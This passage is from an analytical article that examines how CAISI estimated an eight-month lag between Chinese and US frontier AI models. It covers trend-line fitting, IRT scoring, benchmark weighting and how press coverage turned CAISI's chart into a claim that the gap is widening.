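A match also needs a rule for choosing between US models with similar scores. To measure how long ago the US reached a given level, an analyst has to use the earliest US model that qualifies. For example, Epoch AI's index fixes GPT-5 at 150, and *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, more than three months after GPT-5. Pairing a Chinese model at that level with Opus 4.5 instead of GPT-5 would therefore make it look more than three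 months closer to the frontier. CAISI's choice of GPT-5 is consistent with the rule, but CAISI did not state the rule explicitly.

Gringras and Salahshoor use "lag" differently in their audit of academic papers that test outdated models. They define temporal lag as the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the best model available at the time of the test. By that definition, V4 Pro had almost no lag in late April, because GPT-5.5 came out at nearly the same time. Unlike CAISI's time lag, which compares the release dates of two models with the same score, theirs usually compares models with different scores.

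### Measuring the distance between two trend lines

The second method uses many models from each country. An analyst plots their scores against their release dates and fits one line to the US points and another to the Chinese points. The time lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is how long after the US line the Chinese line reaches a given score.

CAISI fitted its lines by least squares, the standard method for drawing a straight line through scattered points. For a line

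score = a + b × t

where t is time in months, least squares chooses the starting level a and the monthly gain b that make the sum of the squared vertical misses as small as possible. The solution for the monthly gain is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ and sᵢ are the release date and score of each model, and t̄ and s̄ are their averages. The line always passes through the average date and average score. Squaring the misses gives outliers a lot of influence, since a model 80 points off the line counts 16 times as much as one that is 20 points off.

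A line reaches score s at time (s − a) / b, so the time lag at that score is

lag(s) = (s − a_PRC) / b_PRC − (s − a_US) / b_US

If the two lines rise at the same rate b, this simplifies to (a_US − a_PRC) / b, the score gap divided by the monthly gain, and the lag is the same at every score. If the lines aren't parallel, the lag varies with the score, so the analyst has to choose how to reduce it to a single number of months.

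CAISI did not publish the lines it fitted, but three US models are enough to show how the fitting works. GPT-5's score here is the rough reading from the chart. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after GPT-5.

| Model | Months after GPT-5 | Capability score | Value on fitted line | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | about 800 | 777 | +23 |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 | 999 | 1078 | −79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | 1260 | 1204 | +56 |

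The US line rises by about 50 points a month. GPT-5 is slightly above the line, so the line passes 800 about two weeks after GPT-5's release. The lag between this line and V4 Pro's own point is 8.0 months, compared with 8.5 months from the direct match.

The lag also depends slightly on the direction of the fit. Least squares treats the date as given and minimises errors in points, but calculating a lag means using the line to convert a score into a date. Fitting dates to scores instead, which minimises errors in months, would give a steeper line from the same three models and a lag of about 7.6 months.

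The example compares V4 Pro's single point with a US line, but the full trend-line method replaces that point with a Chinese line. Suppose V4 Pro is 40 points above the Chinese line, which rises 40 points a month. The Chinese line then reaches V4 Pro's score of 800 a month after V4 Pro did, so the lag between the two lines is a month longer than V4 Pro's own lag behind the US line. A model above its country's trend line looks closer to the frontier than the trend does, and a model below it looks further away.

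The two methods therefore agree only if GPT-5 and V4 Pro both lie close to their countries' lines, or if their distances from the lines happen to cancel out. Unlike the direct match, the lines also use the scores of other models, so one odd result affects them less, but they assume that each country progresses at a steady rate.

### Where CAISI's "about 8 months" comes from

The Decoder's news article *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the estimate as a match between V4 Pro and an older US model. Its caption for CAISI's chart puts V4 Pro at the level of GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

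CAISI's wording points more towards the trend lines than the GPT-5 comparison. Both times it stated the headline result, it cited the chart of capability over time. In the section "Capability Lag Measurement", it wrote of the same chart that the US frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months". That sentence describes a pattern across two series of models, and it is the closest CAISI came to explaining how it measured the lag. The GPT-5 comparison appears in a separate finding, about why V4 Pro looks better in DeepSeek's tests than in CAISI's, and CAISI cites a different chart for it.

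The case isn't conclusive, because the headline is about V4 Pro, whereas the sentence about the frontiers is about Chinese models in general. CAISI may have measured from V4 Pro's point to the US line, as in the example above, or it may have looked at the chart, seen V4 Pro level with GPT-5 and counted the months. It referred readers to the appendix for the method, but the appendix ends after explaining the capability scores. It doesn't give the slope of either line, the score at which CAISI measured the distance between them, or a formula for the lag.

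By early December 2026, CAISI did not appear to have published the fuller account of its method that it promised in May. The one-page appendix to the July report on GLM-5.2 is the most detailed description so far.

On 24 November the centre did ask for public comments on a draft, but that draft is about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the request.

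### The rules CAISI published in July

The May report says only that CAISI fitted its trend lines to "frontier models". The July appendix defines a frontier model as one with a higher capability score than any earlier model from developers in the same country. Models that didn't set a new record for their country therefore don't affect its trend line.

The filter is there because newer models are not always more capable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and capability across 757 models, where 1 would mean that every newer model outranked every older one. Much of the scatter is to be expected, since companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. GPT-5.4 mini is newer than GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 but scores 749, below both. Including it would lower the recent end of the US line and make Chinese models look closer to the best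 American ones than they are.

The filter has two side effects. A model that CAISI never tested can't set a record, so a country's frontier depends partly on which models CAISI chose to evaluate. Also, if two models are equally good but one scores slightly too high by chance, that one is more likely to count as a frontier model. This second effect is probably minor for the US line, because the margins of error on the scores are small compared with the gaps between major releases.

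For the lines, CAISI used frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, because that was when frontier models began to support reasoning, meaning that they work through a problem at length before answering. CAISI didn't specify whether it meant the preview of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, or the full version, which came out that December. It also didn't explain how the rule applies to China, where the line could start with the first record-setting model after o1 or with the first one that could reason.

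This leaves at most 20 months of data before V4 Pro. CAISI's published evaluations up to May covered only five Chinese models, including V4 Pro. The 35 models in the chart may include other Chinese ones, but the Chinese line is probably based on only a few points.

A line fitted to so few points depends heavily on the last one. If five models are evenly spaced in time, the newest one's own score contributes 60% of the line's value at that date. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, so it counts as a frontier model and helps set the trend that CAISI might then have used to measure the Chinese lag. The trend-line result therefore depends more on V4 Pro's individual score than it may seem to.

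The July chart also has shaded regions around the lines, which CAISI calls 95% Working–Hotelling simultaneous confidence bands. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for a trend line covers its height at one date. Across many dates, the chance that at least one of these intervals misses the true line is greater than 5%. A Working–Hotelling band is wider to allow for this. If the assumptions of the fit hold, the band has a 95% chance of containing the entire true line.

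At time t, the band extends above and below the fitted line by

√(2F) × σ̂ × √(1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

In this formula, n is the number of models, σ̂ is the typical size of the scatter around the line, and F is a value that depends on n and comes from a standard statistical table. With eight models, √(2F) is about 3.2; an ordinary interval would use about 2.4 instead. The last part of the formula makes the band narrowest at the average date and wider towards both ends, because a small error in the slope moves the ends of a line further than its middle.

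CAISI described the shaded band as the region of plausible straight-line trends, and rejected any line that leaves it at any point. The band doesn't account for the possibility that progress doesn't follow a straight line. Its formula also assumes that the misses are independent, which is doubtful for a series of record-holders because each score has to be higher than the last.

Whether any of these rules applied in May has to be inferred. The frontier definition and the start at o1 very likely applied, since the two reports appeared ten weeks apart, describe the same statistical model and use the same least-squares method. The bands are less certain. The May caption explains the error bars on individual models but doesn't mention shaded regions, so CAISI may have added the bands later.

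### How many months is 28 points?

CAISI gave V4 Pro's score a margin of ±28 points but published no confidence interval for the eight-month lag. The pace of US progress allows a rough conversion from points to months. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the US frontier gained 460 points in the roughly 8.5 months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that pace, 28 points correspond to about half a month, which would make the lag 8.5 months, plus or minus 0.5.

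That margin is too small because it leaves out every source of error except V4 Pro's score. GPT-5's score, for example, also has an error. If its margin is also ±28 points and the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference between the scores is about 40 points, or 0.7 months.

US progress was also uneven. Opus 4.6, released about six months after GPT-5, scored 199 points higher, a gain of 33 points a month. GPT-5.5 then added 261 points in about two and a half months, which is more than 100 a month. A gain of 28 points takes about 0.8 months at the slower pace and less than 0.3 months at the faster one. The slower pace applies to the upper half of V4 Pro's range, from 800 to 828, because US models passed through those scores soon after GPT-5. For the lower half, from 772 to 800, the number of months depends on how fast US models improved before August 2025, and CAISI's table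 has no scores from that period.

Even these rates are simplifications, because the frontier score stays flat until a company releases a better model and then jumps. In a hypothetical US frontier, one model scores 720 in April 2025, GPT-5 scores exactly 800 in August and a third model scores 880 in November. Matching V4 Pro to the US model with the nearest score would lead to GPT-5 for every value within V4 Pro's margin of error, 772 to 828, so that margin would have no effect on the lag. Matching it to the first US model that scored at least as high would lead to GPT-5 if V4 Pro scored 800 but to the November model if it scored 801, so a single point would shorten the lag by about three months.

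This matters for the match with GPT-5 because the two scores are so close. V4 Pro's true score could easily be slightly above GPT-5's, in which case the first US model to equal it came out later than August 2025. CAISI's looser wording, that V4 Pro "performs similarly" to GPT-5, would still be accurate in that case, but it doesn't settle which US model was the first to equal V4 Pro.

Trend lines remove the jumps but introduce other errors. In the three-model example, the scores were 23, 79 and 56 points away from the line. Suppose a line is fitted to eight evenly spaced models whose scores typically fall 60 points from it. The Working–Hotelling formula then gives a band of ±68 points at the middle of the line and ±124 at either end. At 54 points a month, those are margins of about 1.3 and 2.3 months, several times the half-month from V4 Pro's score alone. These margins are only illustrative,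 because CAISI hasn't published the scatter or the number of models on each line.

The US end of the measurement is more certain than the Chinese end. The US line was near 800 in August 2025, around the middle of the period since o1, where the band is narrow. The Chinese line is measured at its end, in April 2026, where the band is widest. Measuring from V4 Pro's own point avoids the error in the Chinese line, but the result then describes one model rather than China's progress in general.

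CAISI could calculate a proper interval by repeating the whole procedure many times. Each run would draw a plausible set of scores for all the models, identify which ones set records, refit both lines and calculate the lag. If straight lines describe progress fairly well, the spread of the lags would show how uncertain the eight-month estimate is. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version of Epoch AI's index that would make this easier, with better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

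### What a release date measures

Both methods measure time from the day the public could use a model, so they can't show when a laboratory first had the capability. Companies train and test their models before releasing them, and outsiders rarely know for how long.

If OpenAI had a model as capable as GPT-5 u months before releasing GPT-5, and DeepSeek had V4 Pro p months before releasing it, DeepSeek was 8.5 + u − p months behind. This equals the 8.5 months between the public releases only if both companies waited equally long. If OpenAI waited three months and DeepSeek waited one, DeepSeek was 10.5 months behind. If DeepSeek waited longer than OpenAI, it was less than 8.5 months behind.

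CAISI's May caption limited the chart to "publicly released" models. The July caption leaves out those words, and the July results include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered in April only to selected organisations. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified (89.6% to 81.0%) and PortBench (80.1% to 78.0%). GPT-5.5 did better on CTF-Archive-Diamond. So by the time DeepSeek released V4 Pro, at least one US company had a restricted model that matched or beat the best public one in software engineering.

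Even the public date can be ambiguous. According to UK AISI / CAISI, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so people could use the model over the internet up to 11 days before they could run it themselves. V4 Pro also has two dates, April for the preview and August for the official version. Counting from April makes sense because CAISI scored the preview. Dating that score to August would have added almost four months to the lag.

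## How much does the answer depend on CAISI's choices?

CAISI chose the benchmarks, weights, statistical model, test conditions and AI models to put on its chart. A different choice would change the estimated lag only if it moved V4 Pro relative to older US models. For example, if CAISI had stretched its scale by a fifth, GPT-5.5's lead would have grown from 460 to 552 points. But GPT-5 would still have been level with V4 Pro, so the estimated lag would still have been about eight months.

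CAISI did not publish GPT-5's scores from the May evaluation, so outsiders can't directly test whether V4 Pro matches GPT-5. The next best comparison is Opus 4.6, which came out about two and a half months before V4 Pro. Any choice that put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 would cut the estimated lag from eight months to under three.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

Weighting the domains equally makes ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the May table, count as much as the three mathematics tests together. V4 Pro solves 96 or 97% of the problems on each of the three, so they are a poor measure of how good it is at mathematics.

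The quantity p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, measures how strongly a result responds to ability. For a small change in ability, measured in logits,

change in success rate ≈ p × (1 − p) × change in ability

If a model improves by 0.1 logits, or about 17 points on CAISI's scale, its success rate rises by 2.5 percentage points on tasks it solves half the time, but by only about 0.4 percentage points on tasks it solves 96% of the time. The smaller rise equals roughly half a problem out of the 143 in the three mathematics tests.

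A capability score therefore behaves roughly like an average of a model's abilities in the five domains, where each domain's share is proportional to its weight times p × (1 − p). The table estimates these shares for V4 Pro from the nine published benchmarks, assuming all tasks in a benchmark are equally hard. The last two columns show how many percentage points V4 Pro's average score is behind those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 after removing one domain. With all five domains, the gaps are 7.7 and 20.0 points.

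| Domain | Weight | Estimated influence | Behind Opus 4.6 without this domain | Behind GPT-5.5 without this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 20% | 25% | 6.1 | 15.3 |
| Software engineering | 20% | 25% | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Natural sciences | 20% | 16% | 9.7 | 23.6 |
| Abstract reasoning | 20% | 29% | 5.3 | 16.8 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 4% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

ARC-AGI-2 has about seven times as much influence as the three mathematics tests together. This weighting puts V4 Pro at a disadvantage if it is unusually good at mathematics, though harder mathematics problems might have exposed a weakness instead. The older benchmarks in the fit probably also add little information about recent models. For example, the seven models in CAISI's December table all scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro.

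V4 Pro stays behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 whichever single domain is removed, but removing three particular benchmarks nearly closes the gap with Opus 4.6. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, attributed V4 Pro's large deficit to CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Without those three, the averages are 88.9% for GPT-5.5, 84.7% for Opus 4.6 and 84.1% for V4 Pro. V4 Pro would then be about level with Opus 4.6 and two or three months behind the US frontier, which is also where CAISI thought DeepSeek's own tests put it.

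But the six remaining benchmarks don't distinguish well between strong models. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.6 by 261 points in CAISI's fit but by only four percentage points on these six. Excluding the other three benchmarks therefore removes the best evidence for a long lag, but it doesn't provide good evidence that the lag is short.

CAISI committed to the suite in advance, which defends it against the charge of picking tests by their results but doesn't show that a fifth is the right weight for abstract reasoning. By July, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its results table and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Going by the May scores, dropping ARC-AGI-2 would help V4 Pro. Adding ExploitBench may hurt Chinese models, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, but V4 Pro has no published result.

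The mix of benchmarks in an index can change the estimated lag by months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used the same method to compare the Chinese model Kimi K3 with earlier US models on two indices. The lag was about 1.5 months on the one from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and about 5.3 months on Epoch AI's broader index.

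In July, CAISI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also fell further behind on non-public benchmarks than on public ones. Its developer placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but it did much worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Training on public tests could explain this, but so could a real weakness at the kind of work PortBench involves. For V4 Pro, the secrecy of some benchmarks can't fully explain the results, because one of its widest gaps is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI calls public.

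### One score for an uneven model

The 1PL model gives each AI model a single ability score across cybersecurity, programming, science, puzzles and mathematics. V4 Pro's results are uneven enough across these fields to cast doubt on using a single score. Its lead over Opus 4.6 in mathematics suggests it is less than three months behind the US frontier, but in cybersecurity it only ties with the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

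There are probably similar differences between V4 Pro and GPT-5, even though CAISI's estimate matches them. GPT-5's December scores were lower than V4 Pro's on the benchmarks the two models share, so GPT-5 is probably stronger in other areas, and cyber is a likely one. In CAISI's December table, GPT-5 scored 73.5% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, 24 points more than the next-best model listed. CAISI has not published a Cybench score for V4 Pro.

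The July report gives a clearer example, because CAISI fitted one statistical model to all its benchmarks and another to only the cyber ones. Across all the benchmarks, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. On the cyber benchmarks, it performed similarly to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Both lags are valid because they cover different sets of benchmarks.

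Research on AI benchmarks gives some support to using a single score, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component explained 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and that every benchmark was strongly related to that factor.

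However, a common factor easily dominates when a sample contains both weak and strong models. V4 Pro and GPT-5 have similar overall strength, so the remaining fifth or quarter of the variation matters most when comparing them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single capability number predicts benchmark scores well, but warned that it can't describe a model completely. It cites an analysis that found a second component, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which is common in Anthropic's Claude models. Part of V4 Pro's lead over Opus 4.6 in mathematics may therefore reflect a weakness of Claude models.

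Statisticians can relax the assumption and still use IRT. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the 1PL formula and places every AI model and every task on a kind of map. The further a model is from a task, the lower its predicted chance of success. Two models with the same overall ability can then have different positions on the map and do well on different tasks.

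Allowing for several abilities would replace the single figure for V4 Pro's lag with a range, shorter for mathematics and science and longer for hacking and abstract puzzles.

### Do all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally well?

The 1PL model assumes that they do. The two-parameter model (2PL) gives each task its own slope a, called its discrimination:

p = σ(a × (θ − δ))

Success on a task with a steep slope depends heavily on ability, so the result is informative. If the slope is zero, strong and weak models are equally likely to succeed, and the result can't be used to tell them apart. This can happen when a question is badly worded or the scoring program is unreliable.

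Each success counts toward the ability estimate in proportion to its task's slope. *Position* (2025) points out that two AI models with the same accuracy can therefore get different estimates.

In the earlier example of three tasks with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, solving any two gives an ability of 0.80 under the 1PL model. If the slopes are instead 0.5, 1 and 2, the hardest task is also the most informative. A model that solves the two easier tasks then gets 0.50, and one that solves the two harder tasks gets 1.91, a difference of about 245 points on CAISI's scale. With thousands of tasks the effect would normally be much smaller, because many of the differences cancel out.

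Slopes fitted to real questions vary a lot. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted the 2PL model to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the older benchmarks in CAISI's July fit. The slopes had a median of 1.49 and ranged from 0 to 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. The ability estimates still had a rank correlation of 0.857 with plain accuracy, so the two methods ordered the models similarly but not identically.

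CAISI defends the 1PL model as simple and good at prediction. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) independently supports the claim about prediction. The researchers hid some results, fitted several kinds of IRT model to the rest and checked how well each predicted the hidden ones. The alternatives to the 1PL model included the 2PL model, a three-parameter model and one that gives each AI model several abilities. The 1PL model predicted best in three of four categories, while a three-parameter model predicted best in the fourth, by a wide margin.

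A simple statistical model can predict better than a more flexible one even when its assumptions are false, because the flexible one may fit noise in the data. CAISI had at most 35 results per task, which is very few for estimating both a difficulty and a slope. But good average predictions don't guarantee that every AI model's estimated ability is accurate, and CAISI didn't publish its own prediction test.

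The 2PL model could lengthen or shorten V4 Pro's lag. If tasks in PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 have steep slopes, the model would count V4 Pro's failures there more heavily and probably lengthen the lag. If the steepest tasks are in science and mathematics, the lag would probably shrink. The scale would also be harder to interpret, because 400 points would no longer multiply the odds by ten on every task.

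### Are 35 models enough?

AI evaluations usually have many more questions than models, whereas most exams have more test-takers than questions. Jiang and colleagues used simulations to find out how much this affects estimates of ability. They took task characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial results under three common IRT models. Because they had set the true abilities, they could check how well four estimation methods recovered them. They tested 18,000 combinations of conditions.

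Older estimation methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster ones worked at that size, but could produce unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. CAISI's set of 35 models is small, and their abilities may well be clustered because the set was chosen to trace the frontier. CAISI hasn't named its estimation method, so it's hard to tell which of these problems apply. An unreliable ranking would matter most for close comparisons, such as V4 Pro with GPT-5, and much less for V4 Pro with GPT-5.5.

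Combining old and new benchmarks adds another difficulty. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public evidence on AI progress up to 12 August, covering 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. One part of the audit compared six systems' scores on MMLU, an older knowledge test, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. If differences between systems on the old test corresponded to equal differences on the new one, the slope would be 1. The slope was 0.976 in log-odds, the units that IRT uses (95% confidence interval 0.793 to 1.159), and 1.312 in plain percentages.

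This mildly supports CAISI's choice of log-odds. But with six systems, only distortions of about 25% or more can be detected reliably, and Costa estimated that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 23 systems. A distortion affects the estimated lag if GPT-5 and V4 Pro were tested on different sets of benchmarks, because a faulty link between the benchmarks could then shift one model relative to the other. CAISI hasn't published which benchmarks it used for each model.

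Costa cites CAISI's evaluation as a good example of combining ability estimates with controlled token budgets, held-out tasks and cost measurements. The audit also warns that a narrow confidence band doesn't cover changes in tests and procedures. The ±28 points on V4 Pro's score don't include the effect of using a different test suite or a different form of IRT.

CAISI's own staff have given similar advice. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested their methods in simulations and on 22 frontier models across three popular benchmarks. They found that some common calculations give invalid margins of error or rest on assumptions that evaluators don't recognise. According to a summary by Future Ethics, they recommend that evaluators disclose their assumptions, choose an explicit statistical model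 and sometimes report the results of several models.

In May, CAISI named its statistical model and described the weights in words, but gave results for only that one model. It could also have reported the lag under a 2PL fit or without ARC-AGI-2. CAISI has not said that the problem of combining results from different evaluations is solved. Keller, Steed and Bergman list it among the field's open questions in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog.

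### Test conditions

CAISI gave every model the same simple agent program and the same token budget. Brand and Lambert object that developers train their models to work in fuller programs, such as Claude Code or OpenCode. Both would instead run each model in the program that suits it best, with prompts written for that model. Brand thinks this would reveal a smaller gap in true performance between the best open models and the closed ones than Lambert expects.

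Better conditions would probably raise US scores too, so the lag would shrink only if V4 Pro gained more than older US models. SWE-Bench Verified provides slight evidence that it would, because V4 Pro's score dropped more than Opus 4.6's between DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's. But this is only one benchmark, and DeepSeek chose the set-up for its own model's score. PortBench, where V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 16 points, has no outside results to compare with CAISI's.

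Token budgets can matter too, because scores at a fixed budget can understate what systems can do or even change their order, as Costa notes. If the budget had been set in dollars instead of tokens, V4 Pro could have worked considerably longer on each task than GPT-5.4 mini. At the prices CAISI listed, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens, reads 200,000 new tokens and rereads 9.8 million tokens stored by the provider costs about $0.84 with V4 Pro and $1.34 with GPT-5.4 mini. It is unknown whether V4 Pro would solve many more tasks with a dollar budget, or how GPT-5 would do with one.

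CAISI made some choices that favoured V4 Pro, including using maximum reasoning effort and the developer's recommended settings. Switching off system-level safeguards, as CAISI did for leading US models in July, favours the US models. If CAISI did this only for the newest US models, it widened V4 Pro's gap to GPT-5.5 but didn't affect the match with GPT-5. If CAISI also switched off safeguards for GPT-5, that may have raised GPT-5's score too. With safeguards on, V4 Pro might then have matched a slightly newer US model, making the lag shorter.

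### Did the chart leave out Claude Mythos Preview?

CAISI's May chart almost certainly excluded Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI limited the chart to "publicly released" models, and Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview on 7 April only for selected organisations. CAISI did not list all 35 models behind the chart, so this inference relies on the caption's wording.

Including Mythos Preview would hardly have changed the lag. V4 Pro matches a US model from August 2025, and adding a stronger model from April 2026 doesn't change when US developers first reached that level. scaling01 made the same point about Kimi K3, which also scored far below Mythos Preview.

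Adding Mythos Preview could change the trend line's slope slightly. The line through GPT-5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 puts V4 Pro 8.0 months behind. If Mythos Preview scored 1250 points, just below GPT-5.5, the lag would still be 8.0 months. If it scored 1400, it would replace GPT-5.5 as the record-holder, because GPT-5.5 came out later with a lower score, and the lag would be 7.9 months.

The restriction matters more for other comparisons. If Mythos Preview had scored above 1260, V4 Pro would have trailed the best US model by more than 460 points. Anyone estimating how long Chinese developers will need to reach the current US frontier would also have had to use a higher score as the target.

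### What outsiders would need to check the result

Readers could do some checks with only benchmark percentages. If CAISI published GPT-5's results from the May fit, readers could see which benchmarks V4 Pro does better or worse on than GPT-5. A table of scores for all 35 models on the 16 benchmarks would let them try other domain weights, at least approximately, and look for signs that the benchmarks measure more than one ability.

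Other checks need every model's result on every task. These include refitting the scores under the 2PL model, repeating the 1PL fit without one benchmark, testing predictions on hidden results and trying different ways of scoring PortBench. Those results would also show whether V4 Pro fails mainly on hard tasks, as the 1PL model predicts, or on particular kinds of task.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes two further uses. Analysts can check whether each task works as intended, for example whether stronger models solve it more often. They can also check whether a benchmark measures the intended skill or partly reflects something else, such as answer formatting or leaked test questions.

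CAISI published no task-level results with its May or July report. Protecting PortBench is a good reason to keep its tasks secret, but CAISI could still publish the results. A table that identified tasks only by number and benchmark would be enough to refit the scores without revealing any of the programs.

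## Did CAISI say that the gap is growing?

CAISI is not known to have said that the gap is growing. Its report on V4 Pro does not mention the gap growing or shrinking. CAISI's only general statement about the two countries is that the US frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", which suggests a fairly steady gap. The idea that CAISI found a widening gap comes from readers of its chart comparing the two countries' models over time.

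### The official record

CAISI could have removed a sentence about whether the gap was growing when it updated the report on 2 May, though nothing suggests that it did. No complete copy of the earlier version has turned up. A user named nilen1 posted a partial copy on Hacker News, under a title claiming that CAISI "states" that the gap is widening. The key findings and capability results in that copy match the current version and include no such statement. But the copy ends before the section on measuring the lag, and it may date from after the update.

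No explicit claim that the gap is growing has turned up in posts or remarks by CAISI or Commerce Department officials either, though a short social media post would be easy to miss. NIST introduced the report on its list of CAISI updates with the report's opening lines. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in NIST's September 2025 announcement that DeepSeek was far behind, and he later said that Kimi K3 "remains behind" the leading American models. Both remarks were about the size of the US lead, not whether it was growing.

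CAISI came a little closer to describing a trend in December 2025, when it called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. This judged China's pace over a few months, but CAISI gave no matching figure for the US. In the same evaluation, CAISI noted that more Chinese companies were reaching the level of China's best models.

The July reports don't contain the claim that the gap is growing either. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 "lags behind the U.S. frontier", and UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest leading models in cyber. The caption to the Kimi K3 chart describes a trend line for US models only, so there was no Chinese trend line to compare it with.

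### How the chart became a finding

The suggestion that the gap was growing predates CAISI's report and didn't depend on its measurements. When V4 came out, Chris McGuire, a China and technology specialist, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that the gap "may also be widening" because US companies were using AI to speed up the development of their next models. McGuire also pointed to the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

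After CAISI published its chart, people stated the claim more firmly. In early May, enraged_camel started the Hacker News thread whose title describes Chinese models as "falling further behind". One commenter, ollin, had to explain that the source was CAISI's evaluation, so the thread may have linked to someone else's summary.

In the caption under its copy of the chart, The Decoder wrote that the gap is widening "according to CAISI". The article more cautiously describes the report as painting "a picture of a widening gap", and adds that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap.

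On 16 May, Brand and Lambert wrote a sentence presenting the widening gap as CAISI's result and put CAISI's chart directly below it. The chart divides models by country, but Brand and Lambert compared open models with the American frontier. An American open-weight model such as gpt-oss counts as a US model in CAISI's comparison and as an open model in theirs, so a trend in one needn't hold in the other. The title of nilen1's post uses almost the same words as Brand and Lambert's sentence and may well come from it.

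By 26 May, a Bloomberg column had repeated the claim. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once* that the research "found" the gap between DeepSeek and the American frontier to be "widening, not shrinking". This narrows the comparison again, from China as a whole to DeepSeek alone.

These readers had a reason for what they wrote, since CAISI chose to draw straight trend lines and people naturally compare the slopes. If the US line is steeper, the lines move apart. CAISI gave no slopes and didn't comment on them, so readers had to interpret the chart themselves. It is fair to write that the chart appears to show a widening gap, but not that CAISI stated or found one.

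### What a steeper US line would mean

A steeper US line widens both the score gap and the time lag. Suppose the US line rises by b points a month and the Chinese line by d points a month. If the score gap today is G, then t months from now

score gap = G + (b − d) × t

Counting back along the US line from China's present level gives

time lag = score gap / b

Each month the score gap grows by b − d points, so the time lag grows by (b − d)/b = 1 − d/b months.

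CAISI's slopes are unknown, but if, for illustration, US scores rose by 50 points a month and Chinese scores by 35, the score gap would grow by 15 points a month and the time lag by 0.3 months a month. A lag of eight months today would mean a gap of 400 points. A year later, the gap would be 580 points and the lag 11.6 months. A year earlier, the gap would have been 220 points and the lag 4.4 months.

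The lag between two straight lines with different slopes therefore changes over time. An eight-month lag is correct at only one date, so anyone who quotes it has to give that date.

This makes CAISI's sentence hard to reconcile with a strongly widening gap. DeepSeek released R1, its first well-known reasoning model, about 15 months before V4 Pro. If the slopes were 50 and 35, a lag of eight months in April 2026 would have been only 3.5 months when R1 came out, and few people would describe that history by saying that the US "tends to lead" by eight months. If the slopes were 50 and 48, the lag would have changed by only about half a month, and the description would fit well. Either CAISI's lines are closer to parallel than the press reports suggest, or its sentence describes only the most recent part of the chart.

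scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level) from the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level). The two are equal if the trend lines are parallel, but the forward-looking gap is longer if the leader is improving faster. With slopes of 50 points a month for the US and 35 for China, and a gap of 400 points, the backward-looking gap is eight months, but China would need 400 / 35, or about 11.4 months, to reach today's US level. CAISI's estimate is backward-looking, so it isn't a forecast that China will catch up with GPT-5.5 in eight months.

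### How the score gap can grow while the lag stays the same

If progress speeds up, the score gap can grow even while the time lag stays the same. Suppose China repeats US progress exactly eight months later. The score gap is then the number of points the US gained in the last eight months. If the US gains 30 points a month, the gap is 240 points.

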